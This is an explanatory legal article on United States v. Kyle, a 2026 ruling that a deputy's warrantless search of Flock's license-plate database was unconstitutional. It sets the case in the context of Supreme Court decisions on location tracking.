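# United States v. Kyle: the ruling that a warrantless Flock license-plate search was unconstitutional

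## How Flock cameras work and when police need a warrant

*United States v. Kyle* is a federal criminal case in Tulsa, Oklahoma, about whether police need a warrant to look up where a car has been. On October 1, 2026, District Judge Sara Hill held that a sheriff's deputy violated the Fourth Amendment by searching Flock Safety's national database of license-plate records without a warrant. Hill called Flock's system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance," as Constantin reported in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional* (2026). She threw out the evidence that officers had gathered against the driver, Melisa Kyle, after the search began, although nearly every other court that had considered the question had ruled the other way.

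An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and stores the time and place. The technology dates to the 1970s, according to *Clocking Flock*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management. Marlow (2026), in *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), dated its use in the United States to the late 1990s and attributed its recent boom to venture capital and artificial intelligence. Flock started in 2017 and sold cameras first to homeowners' associations, then to police departments. Several other companies sell similar systems. In a lecture reproduced in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, Stanford law professor Orin Kerr attributed Flock's prominence partly to price and partly to sharper images.

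### One car, one record

Flock cameras usually have a solar panel on top and sit on telephone poles, traffic lights or their own poles, though some are mounted on squad cars. A motion sensor triggers the camera. According to Flock Safety (2025), it responds in less than a tenth of a second, fast enough to capture several frames of a car traveling at up to 75 miles per hour, and uses infrared at night. 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records* reports that the camera takes between six and 12 timestamped images. Jon Polly, a security consultant, told Security Management that Flock uses fairly ordinary surveillance cameras, which depend heavily on light and weather and lose accuracy at high speed.

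The camera keeps the images briefly, then sends them, encrypted, to cloud storage. There, according to a Flock Safety brochure, machine-learning software trained on many examples identifies the characters on the plate and the vehicle's make and color. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), contrasted this with basic character recognition, which reports whatever letters and digits it detects, in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Flock trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states, including awkward ones with stacked or undersized characters, and retrains them every week. Each reading gets a confidence score.

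The software's error rate is uncertain. In the Flock article *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, Lieberman (2026) claimed accuracy of over 98 percent for capturing plates, over 96 percent for reading the characters and over 97 percent for identifying the state. If the 96 percent figure refers to whole plates, as many as four readings in 100 could contain an error. Langley gave a much lower error rate, fewer than nine per million, but it counts only errors that a person noticed and reported in alerts to officers, and the system removes doubtful readings before sending those alerts. Security Management could not verify Langley's figure.

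The software also describes the vehicle. *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026) lists the searchable features, which include make, color, body type, decals, racks, toolboxes, temporary plates and the absence of any plate. So an officer can search for the pickup's ladder rack.

According to Flock Safety's *License Plate Reader Policy* (2025), the finished record holds the images, the plate number and state, the vehicle's characteristics, the date, the time and the camera's location. It contains no name or address, which the company often cites in its defense. That defense is fairly weak because an officer can find the registered owner with a routine check of state records, though a photograph of a rear plate rarely shows who was driving.

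How long a record is kept depends on the customer. Flock's default was 30 days until August 13, 2026, when Langley announced a default of seven. Existing customers keep their current periods, so the change does not by itself shorten retention in towns that already have cameras. Raleigh, North Carolina, deletes its data after 30 days unless it is needed for an investigation, according to the city's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. New Hampshire law allows data to be kept for only minutes. Langley justified the seven days with an analysis in which more than 90 percent of searches "without a full plate" took place within a week of the sighting. That figure excludes searches for a full plate, the kind at issue in *Kyle*.

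Alongside the shorter default, Flock introduced an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives keep particular records for an active investigation. Marlow (2026), in *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, cautiously welcomed the shorter default but asked what Evidence Mode would preserve. Little changes for other drivers if it keeps only the sightings that police think are evidence, but data could accumulate indefinitely if it keeps everything a search touches.

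The town's police department owns the pickup's record and decides who else may see it. It can share the record with one agency at a time or with a whole network at once. But Eric Atstupenas, general counsel of the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told Security Management that broad sharing is the default on some platforms, and recalled a police chief who had not known that his department had joined nationwide lookup. State law can also restrict sharing. Flock Safety told California agencies in a notice that they could no longer set up sharing with federal or out-of-state agencies, even by mistake.

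Flock does not disclose how many cameras it has installed. DeFlock, a volunteer project that maps plate readers, estimates more than 100,000. Marlow's August article said there were more than 120,000, and Fox Business' *Flock Safety instituting new privacy measures in response to backlash* gave the same figure for camera locations, across 49 states. Flock advertises more than 20 billion plate readings a month and more than 4,800 connected police agencies on its *National LPR Network* page. Security Management counted 7,000 agencies as Flock customers, out of more than 17,000 in the country. The two agency figures may differ because not every customer joins the national network. At 20 billion readings a month across 120,000 cameras, the average camera logs about 5,500 passing vehicles a day.

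### Three ways to use the records

A historical query searches stored records for where a vehicle has been. An officer types in a plate, and the system returns the sightings that the officer's agency has permission to see, with photographs, times and places. In *Kyle*, a search for one plate returned more than 50 records from one month. Because the system records every vehicle that passes, the query works on any driver, including one nobody suspected when the cameras took the pictures. Machine learning turns the photographs into text before the search, and the lookup itself needs no artificial intelligence.

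Before the results appear, the officer has to give a reason, which the system logs with the username, date, time and plate. Marlow reported that officers once got searches through by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe." Flock later replaced the text box with a menu of reasons, and Langley has promised to require a case code for every police search by the end of 2026, except in emergencies. The Tulsa deputy, Freddie Alaniz, gave "traffic violation" and "investigation," although all he knew was that the car had a California plate. A menu or a code gives a later auditor something to check, but the officer still decides alone whether to search. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which litigates against plate readers, objected to this. "Police officers are the ones deciding who and when to search," he told Rankin and Lauer, who covered the changes in *Flock Safety says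 it will totally be better* (2026).

A hot list is a list of wanted plates, and the system alerts officers when a camera reads one of them. Some entries come from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which lists stolen vehicles, and others from public alerts for missing children and older people. Agencies can also add plates. The software compares both the plate and the issuing state with the list and drops low-confidence readings, and Flock tells officers to confirm the plate by eye before they act. Unlike a historical query, an alert gives only one location at one moment, for a car that somebody has already listed for a reason. But if a plate stays on a hot list for a month, the alerts could form a trail much like the one that Alaniz pulled up in seconds.

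An officer can also search by description, without a plate number. Kerr's example, in Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges*, was a dark SUV with a damaged rear bumper. The officer can also ask for every vehicle that passed a given place at a given time. Such a search usually starts from a crime with no suspect, and it can return the cars of many people who had nothing to do with the crime.

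Flock's FreeForm feature also uses machine learning. Users type an ordinary phrase, as they would in a web search engine, and image recognition finds matching pictures. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of FreeForm searches for people, including "person on skateboard." That is hard to reconcile with Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), which says the plate readers cannot be used to find people. Flock also sells video cameras, which may explain some of the difference.

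Hill's ruling concerned a historical query. Her reasoning may not extend to all three uses, because she objected to a record of someone's whereabouts over an extended period, and an alert for a stolen car does not produce one.

### What the Fourth Amendment requires

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. "Search" here has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: a government act that intrudes on a constitutionally protected interest. Opening a parked car's trunk is a search in this sense, but reading its license plate is not. It is therefore an open question whether police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they query Flock's database.

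If a query is a search under the Fourth Amendment, police generally need a warrant, which is a judge's written permission. They must get it beforehand by swearing to facts that justify the search. The most familiar exception is for emergencies. If a query is not a search, the amendment does not require the officer to have any reason for it, and the only limits are state law, department policy and Flock's own rules.

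Courts mainly decide whether police need a warrant by asking whether the person had an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Hill gave an everyday example, quoted in Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026). A friend might mention seeing someone's car near the store last week, but nobody expects an acquaintance, let alone a police officer, to produce a log of everywhere the car has been for 30 days, with photographs, and offer to share it nationwide. Flock argues that a plate on a public road is visible to anyone, and that a photograph of it at a fixed point is much more like the friend's remark than the log. Both sides can cite Supreme Court decisions about tracking people in public.

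To issue a warrant, a judge must find probable cause, meaning facts that make it fairly likely that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court has declined to define that likelihood as a percentage. For example, if a store clerk sees a man pocket a watch and drive off, and an officer finds the same car outside the man's house an hour later, those facts would probably be enough for a warrant to search the house for the watch.

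Reasonable suspicion is a lower standard that allows police only to detain someone briefly while they investigate. An officer who sees a stranger trying the door handles along a row of parked cars at three in the morning can stop the stranger and ask questions, but could not get a warrant for the stranger's home on that alone. Reasonable suspicion still requires specific facts, not just a hunch. According to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), Alaniz was acting at most on a hunch when he ran the query, and more likely on idle curiosity.

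The usual remedy for an unlawful search in a criminal case is suppression, a court order barring prosecutors from using the evidence at trial. If police break into a garage without a warrant, or a legal exception that excuses them from needing one, and find a stolen bicycle, the jury may never hear about the bicycle. The order normally also covers any evidence the bicycle led them to. Prosecutors can still go ahead with other evidence, but in a drug case the drugs are often most of what they have.

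Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors may use evidence from an unlawful search if police reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The Supreme Court set out the rule in *United States v. Leon* (1984), reasoning that suppression exists to deter police misconduct and has nothing to deter when the officer behaved reasonably. The standard case is an officer who carries out a warrant as written and later learns that the judge should not have signed it. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), the Court extended the exception to officers who follow binding appeals-court rulings that a later decision overturns. For plate readers, the exception could matter as much as the constitutional question, because a judge can hold that a query was an unlawful search and still admit the evidence it led to.

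### Which courts a ruling binds

Federal trials take place in 94 district courts, the lowest of three levels of federal courts. Hill sits in the one for the Northern District of Oklahoma. Her ruling decides this case but binds no other court. Other judges may cite it if they find it persuasive, or ignore it. In September 2026, a few weeks before Hill's decision, Judge Virginia Phillips of the Central District of California held that querying Flock's database is not a search, and both rulings stand. District judges don't have to follow even other judges in their own district. Flock's own list of court decisions includes *United States v. Acosta* (2025), from the same Oklahoma district as *Kyle*.

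The 13 federal courts of appeals are above the district courts, and most cover a group of states. The Tenth Circuit hears appeals from Oklahoma and five other states, and its published decisions bind every federal district court in those six. The Supreme Court, the highest court, chooses which cases it hears, often because appeals courts have disagreed. Its interpretation of the US Constitution binds every federal and state court. State courts may interpret their own constitutions as giving drivers more protection than the federal one, but not less.

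Hill noted that neither the Tenth Circuit nor the Supreme Court had decided whether a plate-reader query is a search, so she was free to disagree with the other Oklahoma judges. The lack of appellate rulings also matters to whether Alaniz acted in good faith, because the only decisions on plate readers to rely on were nonbinding ones from district courts. Prosecutors in such cases can still argue that older Supreme Court decisions about watching cars on public roads gave officers a sufficient legal basis.

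## The Tulsa County traffic stop

In May 2026, Deputy Alaniz was parked beside an Oklahoma highway when Melisa Kyle drove past in a Mazda SUV. According to Reason, a plate reader on his patrol car picked up the Mazda's California plate. Alaniz pulled out and followed, and Carscoops' *Federal Circuit Judge Rules Monthlong Warrantless License Plate Tracking Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Hill as writing that he did so "for no apparent reason other than" the plate. A social media post reproduced in that article identifies Alaniz as also being a Drug Enforcement Administration task force officer, which might explain his interest in the car.

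The Mazda's plate was a poor indication of where its driver lived. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that the car was a rental, and rental cars often carry plates from states where their drivers have never lived. A local news story linked by Carscoops describes Kyle as a woman from southwest Missouri.

### What the plate search showed

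Gougherty (2026) reported in *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows* that Alaniz had access to two ALPR systems, Flock and Vehicle Manager. They gave him at least 30 days of location records from several states. Before he stopped Kyle, he ran her plate through Flock and entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. *Reason* noted that he had not yet seen a violation or gathered any evidence of a crime.

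Flock returned more than 50 records from the previous month. According to Constantin, they showed a brief trip from Locust Grove, a small town east of Tulsa, to the California-Arizona border and back toward Missouri. The drive is more than 1,000 miles each way. Fifty records in 30 days is fewer than two a day, so Alaniz had a series of points along a route, with long gaps between them. The count covers only Flock's records, and nobody has reported what Vehicle Manager added.

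Alaniz now knew roughly where the Mazda had been and that it had turned around soon after reaching the border, but not why it had gone there, what it was carrying or who had been driving. Hill described the results as records of Kyle's whereabouts for an entire month. But a plate search tracks a car, whoever is driving it, and if Kyle had rented the Mazda for only part of that month, some of the sightings would be of other customers. The news coverage also omits how long she had been renting it.

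### The reason for the stop

Reports differ on why Alaniz stopped Kyle. Constantin wrote that he stopped her for following another car too closely, and that Hill found this stop lawful. Smalley's *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (2026) said she changed lanes without a turn signal, as did 404 Media's account, which was summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026). Carscoops and Gougherty refer to more than one traffic violation, so Alaniz may have cited both, and each reporter may have mentioned only one.

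The timing of the violation matters more than its type. Smalley put the lane change before the Flock search, which would have given Alaniz at least some basis for typing "traffic violation." That seems inconsistent with Hill's finding, quoted by Reason, that at the time of the searches "all Alaniz knew was that the vehicle had a California license plate." The judge's words are the better evidence, so the violation almost certainly came after the search.

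Hill nevertheless found the stop lawful when it began. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a driver if they have enough reason to believe the driver broke a traffic rule, even if they really want to investigate something else. Alaniz's interest in the California plate therefore did not make the stop unlawful. The rule gives police broad discretion, because an officer who follows a car long enough will usually see a traffic violation.

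### From a warning to a drug search

After pulling Kyle over, Alaniz asked about her travels "while he continued to review the ALPR systems," Hill wrote, according to Bot Mutiny. He compared her answers with the records on his screen, which already showed much of her route. Kyle presumably did not know he was doing this.

Alaniz gave her a warning for the traffic violation. According to Constantin, he then told her that short trips to California usually meant drug trafficking and asked to search the car. By then he had the plate, the travel records and whatever Kyle had told him about the trip. None of the reports mentions a smell of drugs, anything suspicious in plain view or a tip from an informant.

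Kyle refused. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Florida v. Bostick* (1991), her refusal alone was not grounds for detaining her, but Alaniz held her until a drug dog could check the car. A trained dog's signal usually gives officers probable cause to search a car, and they don't need a warrant, partly because the driver could leave before they got one. The dog presumably signaled, because officers then searched the Mazda. They found 91 pounds (41 kilograms) of methamphetamine and arrested her.

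Prosecutors charged Kyle with possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute it, according to a Washington Post report cited by Constantin. Federal law sets a ten-year minimum sentence for distributing, or intending to distribute, 500 grams or more of a mixture containing the drug, and the Mazda held more than 80 times that amount. Kyle asked the court to suppress the evidence, and Hill agreed on two separate grounds: Alaniz had held Kyle too long, and his search of the plate records was unlawful.

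### How long a traffic stop may last

The limit comes from *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015). A Nebraska police officer stopped Dennys Rodriguez just after midnight for briefly driving onto a highway shoulder. The officer checked the papers of Rodriguez and his passenger, asked about their trip and wrote a warning. He had a drug dog with him and asked to walk it around the car. When Rodriguez said no, the officer made him wait for a second officer. The dog signaled drugs seven or eight minutes after the officer issued the warning, and a search turned up a large bag of methamphetamine.

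The Supreme Court, by six votes to three, rejected the appeals court's view that such a short delay did not matter. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that a traffic stop may last only as long as police need to deal with the violation and related safety concerns. This work includes checking the driver's license, registration and insurance, and looking for outstanding warrants. Officers may also ask about other matters, or walk a dog around the car, as long as this does not lengthen the stop. Once they have finished the traffic work, or reasonably should have, they need reasonable suspicion of another crime to keep holding a driver who wants to leave.

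An officer can't get around the rule by writing the ticket slowly until the dog arrives. The test is whether the dog's check adds time to the stop, regardless of whether it comes before or after the ticket.

The Supreme Court sent Rodriguez's case back to the appeals court, which still let prosecutors use the drugs under the good-faith exception, because the officer had followed that court's earlier rulings. Alaniz could hardly make the same argument about the delay, because the Supreme Court had decided *Rodriguez* 11 years before he stopped Kyle.

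The traffic part of Kyle's stop had ended by the time Alaniz gave her the warning, and may have ended sooner if reading plate records and asking about them had already slowed him down. Lawyers use the term "Rodriguez moment," discussed in *United States v. Leon* (Garner, 2024), for the point when an officer prolongs a stop by turning from the traffic violation to another investigation. A court considers what the officer knew at that moment, so the 91 pounds of methamphetamine, which Alaniz didn't yet know about, could not help justify the wait for the dog.

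### Why a quick trip to California was not enough

Hill held that Alaniz lacked reasonable suspicion to turn the traffic stop into a drug investigation. In a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny, she wrote that the factors the government relied on were "the same type of circumstances that everyday Americans encounter on long road trips." For example, someone might drive to the California border and straight back to pick up a relative, attend a funeral or deliver furniture.

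The government's position had some basis. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002) that courts must consider all the circumstances together, and several facts that look innocent separately can add up to reasonable suspicion. Driving more than 2,000 miles in a rental car for a very short visit is at least unusual, and drug couriers do make trips like that, but so do other people. Alaniz's claim that short trips to California usually mean trafficking would need some evidence about how often they don't. An officer's experience is a weak guide here, because officers tend to learn what was in the cars they searched but rarely what was in the ones they let go.

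The Tenth Circuit had considered a very similar stop three months earlier. An Oklahoma trooper pulled over a rental car for going four miles per hour over the speed limit, according to the federal defenders' case summary *Tenth Circuit Vacates Conviction*. While preparing a warning, he asked the two men about their trip. The passenger said they had spent a few days wandering through several states, including California, and the driver said they had come for the scenery, according to the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Robbins* (2026). The trooper thought their accounts were inconsistent and called for a dog. Officers found 100 pounds of methamphetamine.

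The Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that the trooper had no grounds for prolonging the stop. It said travelers might mishear a question, misremember a detail or think the trip is none of the trooper's business. It added that suspicion may be reasonable when an inconsistency "indisputably shows that the driver or passenger is lying."

Plate records could supply that kind of proof. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Ramdial* (2025), a police sergeant looked up a Nissan's plate during a stop, though he later admitted he had no reasonable suspicion of a crime at the time. The driver, Ramdial, claimed to have been at a convention in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Database records showed the car heading east in Gallup, well west of Albuquerque, earlier that day. Alaniz made the same kind of comparison, but the reports of Kyle's stop mention no conflict between her answers and the records.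 He seems to have become suspicious because the trip was short, rather than because of any lie about it.

The California plate added very little. In *Vasquez v. Lewis* (2016), the Tenth Circuit ruled against two Kansas troopers who had held a Colorado driver for a drug dog, and criticized them for relying on his home state. A federal judge later barred the Kansas Highway Patrol from improperly considering where drivers come from. In January 2026, a divided Tenth Circuit partly reversed that order, saying the plaintiffs had not shown a need for anything beyond mandatory training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kansas Highway Patrol Gets Partial Reversal in Traffic Stop Case* (2026). The reversal concerned how far a judge may go in supervising troopers and did not make an out-of-state plate a good reason to detain anyone.

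Hill's remark about long road trips suggests that she thought Alaniz had too little to justify prolonging the stop, even with the Flock records. Without them, he would have had almost nothing except the plate and Kyle's answers. Officers found the drugs only after he had prolonged the stop, so the ruling on its length could by itself keep the drugs out of the trial, even if a higher court decided that he didn't need a warrant to search Flock.

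## The Supreme Court cases on tracking people in public

It is harder to say whether Alaniz also needed a warrant to search Flock. The Supreme Court has not ruled on plate readers, so judges have to reason mainly from four of its decisions on other ways of tracking people: a radio beeper (1983), a GPS device (2012), cell-tower records (2018) and Google's location records (*Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). The Court held that police had carried out a search in every case but the first.

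For much of the 20th century, whether police had conducted a search depended on physical intrusion. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Court held that tapping a phone line was not a search because officers had not trespassed on the suspect's property. It abandoned that view in *Katz v. United States* (1967), where FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a phone booth. The device never penetrated the booth, but the Court held that the caller had justifiably relied on his privacy there. The test of a reasonable expectation of privacy comes from *Katz*.

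### Knotts: a beeper in a drum of chloroform

*United States v. Knotts* (1983) began when the manufacturer 3M told a Minnesota narcotics investigator that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals that could be used to make drugs. Officers learned that Armstrong was now buying similar chemicals from a Minneapolis supplier. With the supplier's consent, they hid a beeper, a small radio transmitter, in a five-gallon drum of chloroform, which Armstrong then bought.

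Officers followed the drum by eye and by radio. Armstrong took it to Darryl Petschen, who drove it into Wisconsin. When Petschen began driving evasively, the officers stopped following him and lost the signal at about the same time. About an hour later, a receiver in a helicopter picked up the signal, now stationary, near a secluded cabin that Knotts occupied. Officers watched the cabin on and off for three days, obtained a search warrant and found a drug laboratory with enough chemicals to make 14 pounds of amphetamine. Knotts received a five-year sentence.

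The beeper produced very little location data by later standards. The data covered one journey of a few hours, with a long gap, and the last position mattered most.

All nine justices agreed that following the signal was not a search. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for five of them that someone driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy "in his movements from one place to another." Anyone watching could have seen which roads Petschen took, where he stopped and where he turned off onto private land. Rehnquist reasoned that the beeper only made the police more efficient, much as a searchlight would. This slightly understated the beeper's role, because the officers on the road had lost Petschen and could not have found the cabin by eye. Rehnquist acknowledged this, but thought it enough that a police car could have followed Petschen all the way there.

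Knotts argued that such a ruling would let police watch any citizen around the clock without a judge knowing. The Court saw little sign of such abuse. Rehnquist wrote that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever occurred, there would be "time enough then" to decide whether different constitutional principles applied. He did not say what would count as a dragnet. A camera network that records every passing car could plausibly count, but he left open whether different principles would apply to one.

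The Court also did not rule on the planting of the beeper, because Knotts had challenged only the monitoring. Justice William Brennan wrote that a challenge to both would have made the case much harder. Nor did the Court decide whether police could use a beeper to learn about the inside of a home, because the officers had not used the signal to learn anything about the inside of the cabin. A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the Court held that monitoring a beeper inside a private home was a search, because it could reveal whether an object or a person was there at a particular time.

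### Jones: 28 days of GPS tracking

Brennan's point about planting a device came up again in the case of Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner whom police in Washington, D.C., suspected of dealing drugs. Agents got a warrant to put a GPS tracker on a Jeep that he drove. They attached it one day after the warrant expired, and in Maryland, where the warrant did not apply. The tracker reported the Jeep's movements for 28 days and generated more than 2,000 pages of data, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Jones*. Prosecutors used the data to tie Jones to a stash house, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones*, and he received a life sentence.

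In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that the agents had conducted a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five, relied on the physical intrusion. The government had placed a device on a man's private property to gather information, which would have been a search even when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. On this view, *Katz* had added protection for privacy without removing the older protection for property.

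Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three others, thought it was irrelevant that the GPS device had been attached to the car. In a passage quoted by the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court rules attaching GPS device to car is a search*, he imagined the government persuading manufacturers to build a GPS tracker into every car. Police could then follow anyone without touching a vehicle, and Scalia's theory would offer no protection. Alito also accused Scalia of applying 18th-century tort law. Scalia called that a distortion and said he was applying an 18th-century guarantee against unreasonable searches.

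Alito focused on how long the tracking lasted. He reasoned that before computers, following a suspect for weeks took so many officers that police rarely did it, so people reasonably expected that nobody was secretly cataloging every trip their car made. He accepted short-term tracking on public streets. He didn't say exactly when longer tracking became a search, but he was sure it had become one before four weeks had passed.

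Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave Scalia his fifth vote. In a separate opinion, she agreed with Alito about long-term tracking and added that even brief monitoring could reveal a great deal about someone's family, politics, religion and sex life. Her examples included trips to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a strip club and a criminal defense lawyer. Five justices, including Sotomayor, therefore believed that a month of GPS tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, although the Court's official holding concerned only the attachment of the GPS device.

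Scalia left open whether electronic tracking without a trespass could also violate the Fourth Amendment. Plate-reader cases depend on that question because a roadside camera photographs a car without attaching anything to it. His opinion therefore doesn't help drivers challenge plate-reader searches, but Alito's might.

### The third-party doctrine

Officers in *Knotts* and *Jones* collected the location data themselves. When a company already holds the data, prosecutors can also invoke the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to others.

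The third-party doctrine comes from two cases in the 1970s. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in canceled checks and deposit slips held by his bank. He had revealed his finances to the bank's employees and taken the risk that they would pass the information on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialed on his home phone. He had given them to the phone company so that it could connect his calls, much as earlier callers gave numbers to a human operator.

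Police can therefore often obtain such records without a warrant or probable cause. This was reasonable for deposit slips, but phone and internet companies now hold far more about their customers than banks did in 1976. Sotomayor suggested in *Jones* that the Court might need to reconsider the doctrine.

The doctrine doesn't fit plate readers very well, because a driver gives nothing to Flock and the town's police department owns the record. But the argument from public roads rests on a similar idea. Rehnquist quoted *Smith* at length in *Knotts* and wrote that Petschen had "voluntarily conveyed" his route to anyone who wanted to look.

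### Carpenter: the whole of a person's movements

Police investigating a string of robberies at RadioShack stores suspected Timothy Carpenter and wanted to know where his phone had been. Whenever a phone connects to a cell tower, the wireless carrier records the time and the tower, which gives a rough location. A federal law, the Stored Communications Act, let prosecutors get a court order for such records without probable cause, as long as they offered specific facts showing that the records were likely relevant to an investigation.

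The government obtained 12,898 location points covering 127 days, an average of 101 a day, according to Constitutional Law Reporter (2018). Each point placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The records were far too coarse to identify a building, but prosecutors used them to place him near the robberies.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court ruled 5–4 for Carpenter. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, which Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan joined, according to Lawfare. Roberts adopted the view, expressed by five justices in *Jones*, that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements. Getting seven days of cell-site records was therefore a search, for which police generally need a warrant.

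Roberts considered phone records more intrusive than GPS tracking of a car. People get out of their cars, but they carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. With a GPS tracker, police also have to choose a suspect first and can only learn where the car goes after that. Carriers keep records on every customer, so police can look up where any of them was months earlier, at almost no cost.

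He refused to apply the third-party doctrine for two reasons. A long record of someone's locations reveals far more than a list of dialed numbers. Phone users also do not share their locations in the ordinary sense, because a phone produces the records automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one. He wrote that people keep some Fourth Amendment protection even after "venturing into the public sphere," in a passage quoted in the American Constitution Society's *Carpenter Fails to Cabin Katz as Miller Grinds to a Halt*.

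Roberts called the decision narrow. He left open whether police could get less than seven days of records without a warrant, and whether they needed one for real-time tracking or for "tower dumps," in which a carrier lists every phone that connected to a particular tower during a set period. *Miller* and *Smith* remained good law for the kinds of records they covered, and police could still act without a warrant in an emergency.

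Roberts also said he was not questioning conventional surveillance tools "such as security cameras." This limit doesn't clearly help either side in a dispute over plate readers. A Flock camera is a kind of security camera, but in 2018 a conventional one did not let an officer in Oklahoma search for a car's appearances in several other states.

Each of the four dissenters wrote an opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy called the seven-day line arbitrary and argued that bank records can reveal as much as location records, including which clinics people visit and which political groups they support. His objection is a good one, and Roberts's distinction between bank and location records is not easy to apply to new kinds of data. Although Carpenter won at the Supreme Court, the appeals court still upheld his convictions in 2019 under the good-faith exception, because officers had reasonably relied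 on the federal law.

### Chatrie: two hours of Google data

On May 20, 2019, a gunman stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Security footage and witnesses suggested he had been talking on a phone beforehand, but police could not identify him. About three weeks later they obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to disclose which phones were in a given area at a given time.

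The warrant was for data from Google's Location History, a feature that more than 500 million people had turned on. The feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. It could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on, and it kept running when the phone was idle.

The search had three steps. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union within half an hour of the robbery. Police chose nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had gone over two hours, inside or outside that circle. Police then chose three of the nine and got their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it. At one reading every two minutes, two hours of his data would contain about 60 location points.

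Chatrie asked the trial judge to suppress the data. The judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception, and Chatrie pleaded guilty and appealed. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals split seven to seven on whether police had conducted a search. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that they had. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons.

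The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to count as a search. *Carpenter* had left that question open, and in *Knotts* the Court had allowed police to follow a car for hours. Kagan replied that a single trip can be private, citing Sotomayor's examples from *Jones*. Police could also use two hours of data to see who had attended a gun show or a political rally.

More fundamentally, she wrote, the Fourth Amendment applies however little police learn. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house. The agents in *Katz* recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. A minimum period would also raise the question of when a new period begins. If police could have six hours without a warrant, could they ask for 6 a.m. to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.?

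Kagan's best argument was that when a company has already recorded everyone's movements, police can wait until they know which two hours matter and then ask for exactly those. A tracker put on a car for two hours gives them only what happens during that time. She wrote that a short request to the company is therefore mostly a convenience for police and does little to limit their power.

Kagan distinguished *Knotts* because the beeper in that case was rudimentary and officers had followed it only on public roads. Location History went wherever the phone went, and for some of the nine users in the second step it showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. The government's lawyer conceded that tracking someone into a home, even for two hours, would probably be a search, but noted that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers can't know beforehand what they will find, so whether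 they are conducting a search cannot depend on the result.

The government's other argument was the third-party doctrine. It said that people need phones but not Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on. Kagan was unimpressed by how Google had got them to do so. Google prompted users repeatedly and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. In the prompt, Google did not tell users how often or how precisely it would record their locations, or that police might get the data.

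She also doubted that judges could sensibly decide the question by counting users. The government's lawyer had said that the case would be much closer if 80 percent of active account holders used the feature. By that reasoning, a person's constitutional rights could change with an app's popularity. Almost everything on a smartphone requires a choice, including sending an email or storing a photo with an outside company. If people gave up Fourth Amendment protection with each choice, very little on a phone would stay protected. Kagan concluded that people do not lose that protection by doing ordinary things with their phones.

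She did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*. But according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the decision casts serious doubt on whether the third-party doctrine still applies to digital information.

### Gorsuch's property argument and Alito's dissent

Gorsuch would have dropped the expectation-of-privacy test. He argued that it has no basis in the Fourth Amendment's text and that nobody knows whether it depends on what people actually expect or what they ought to expect. He also asked the majority why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two invaded his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long without a warrant.

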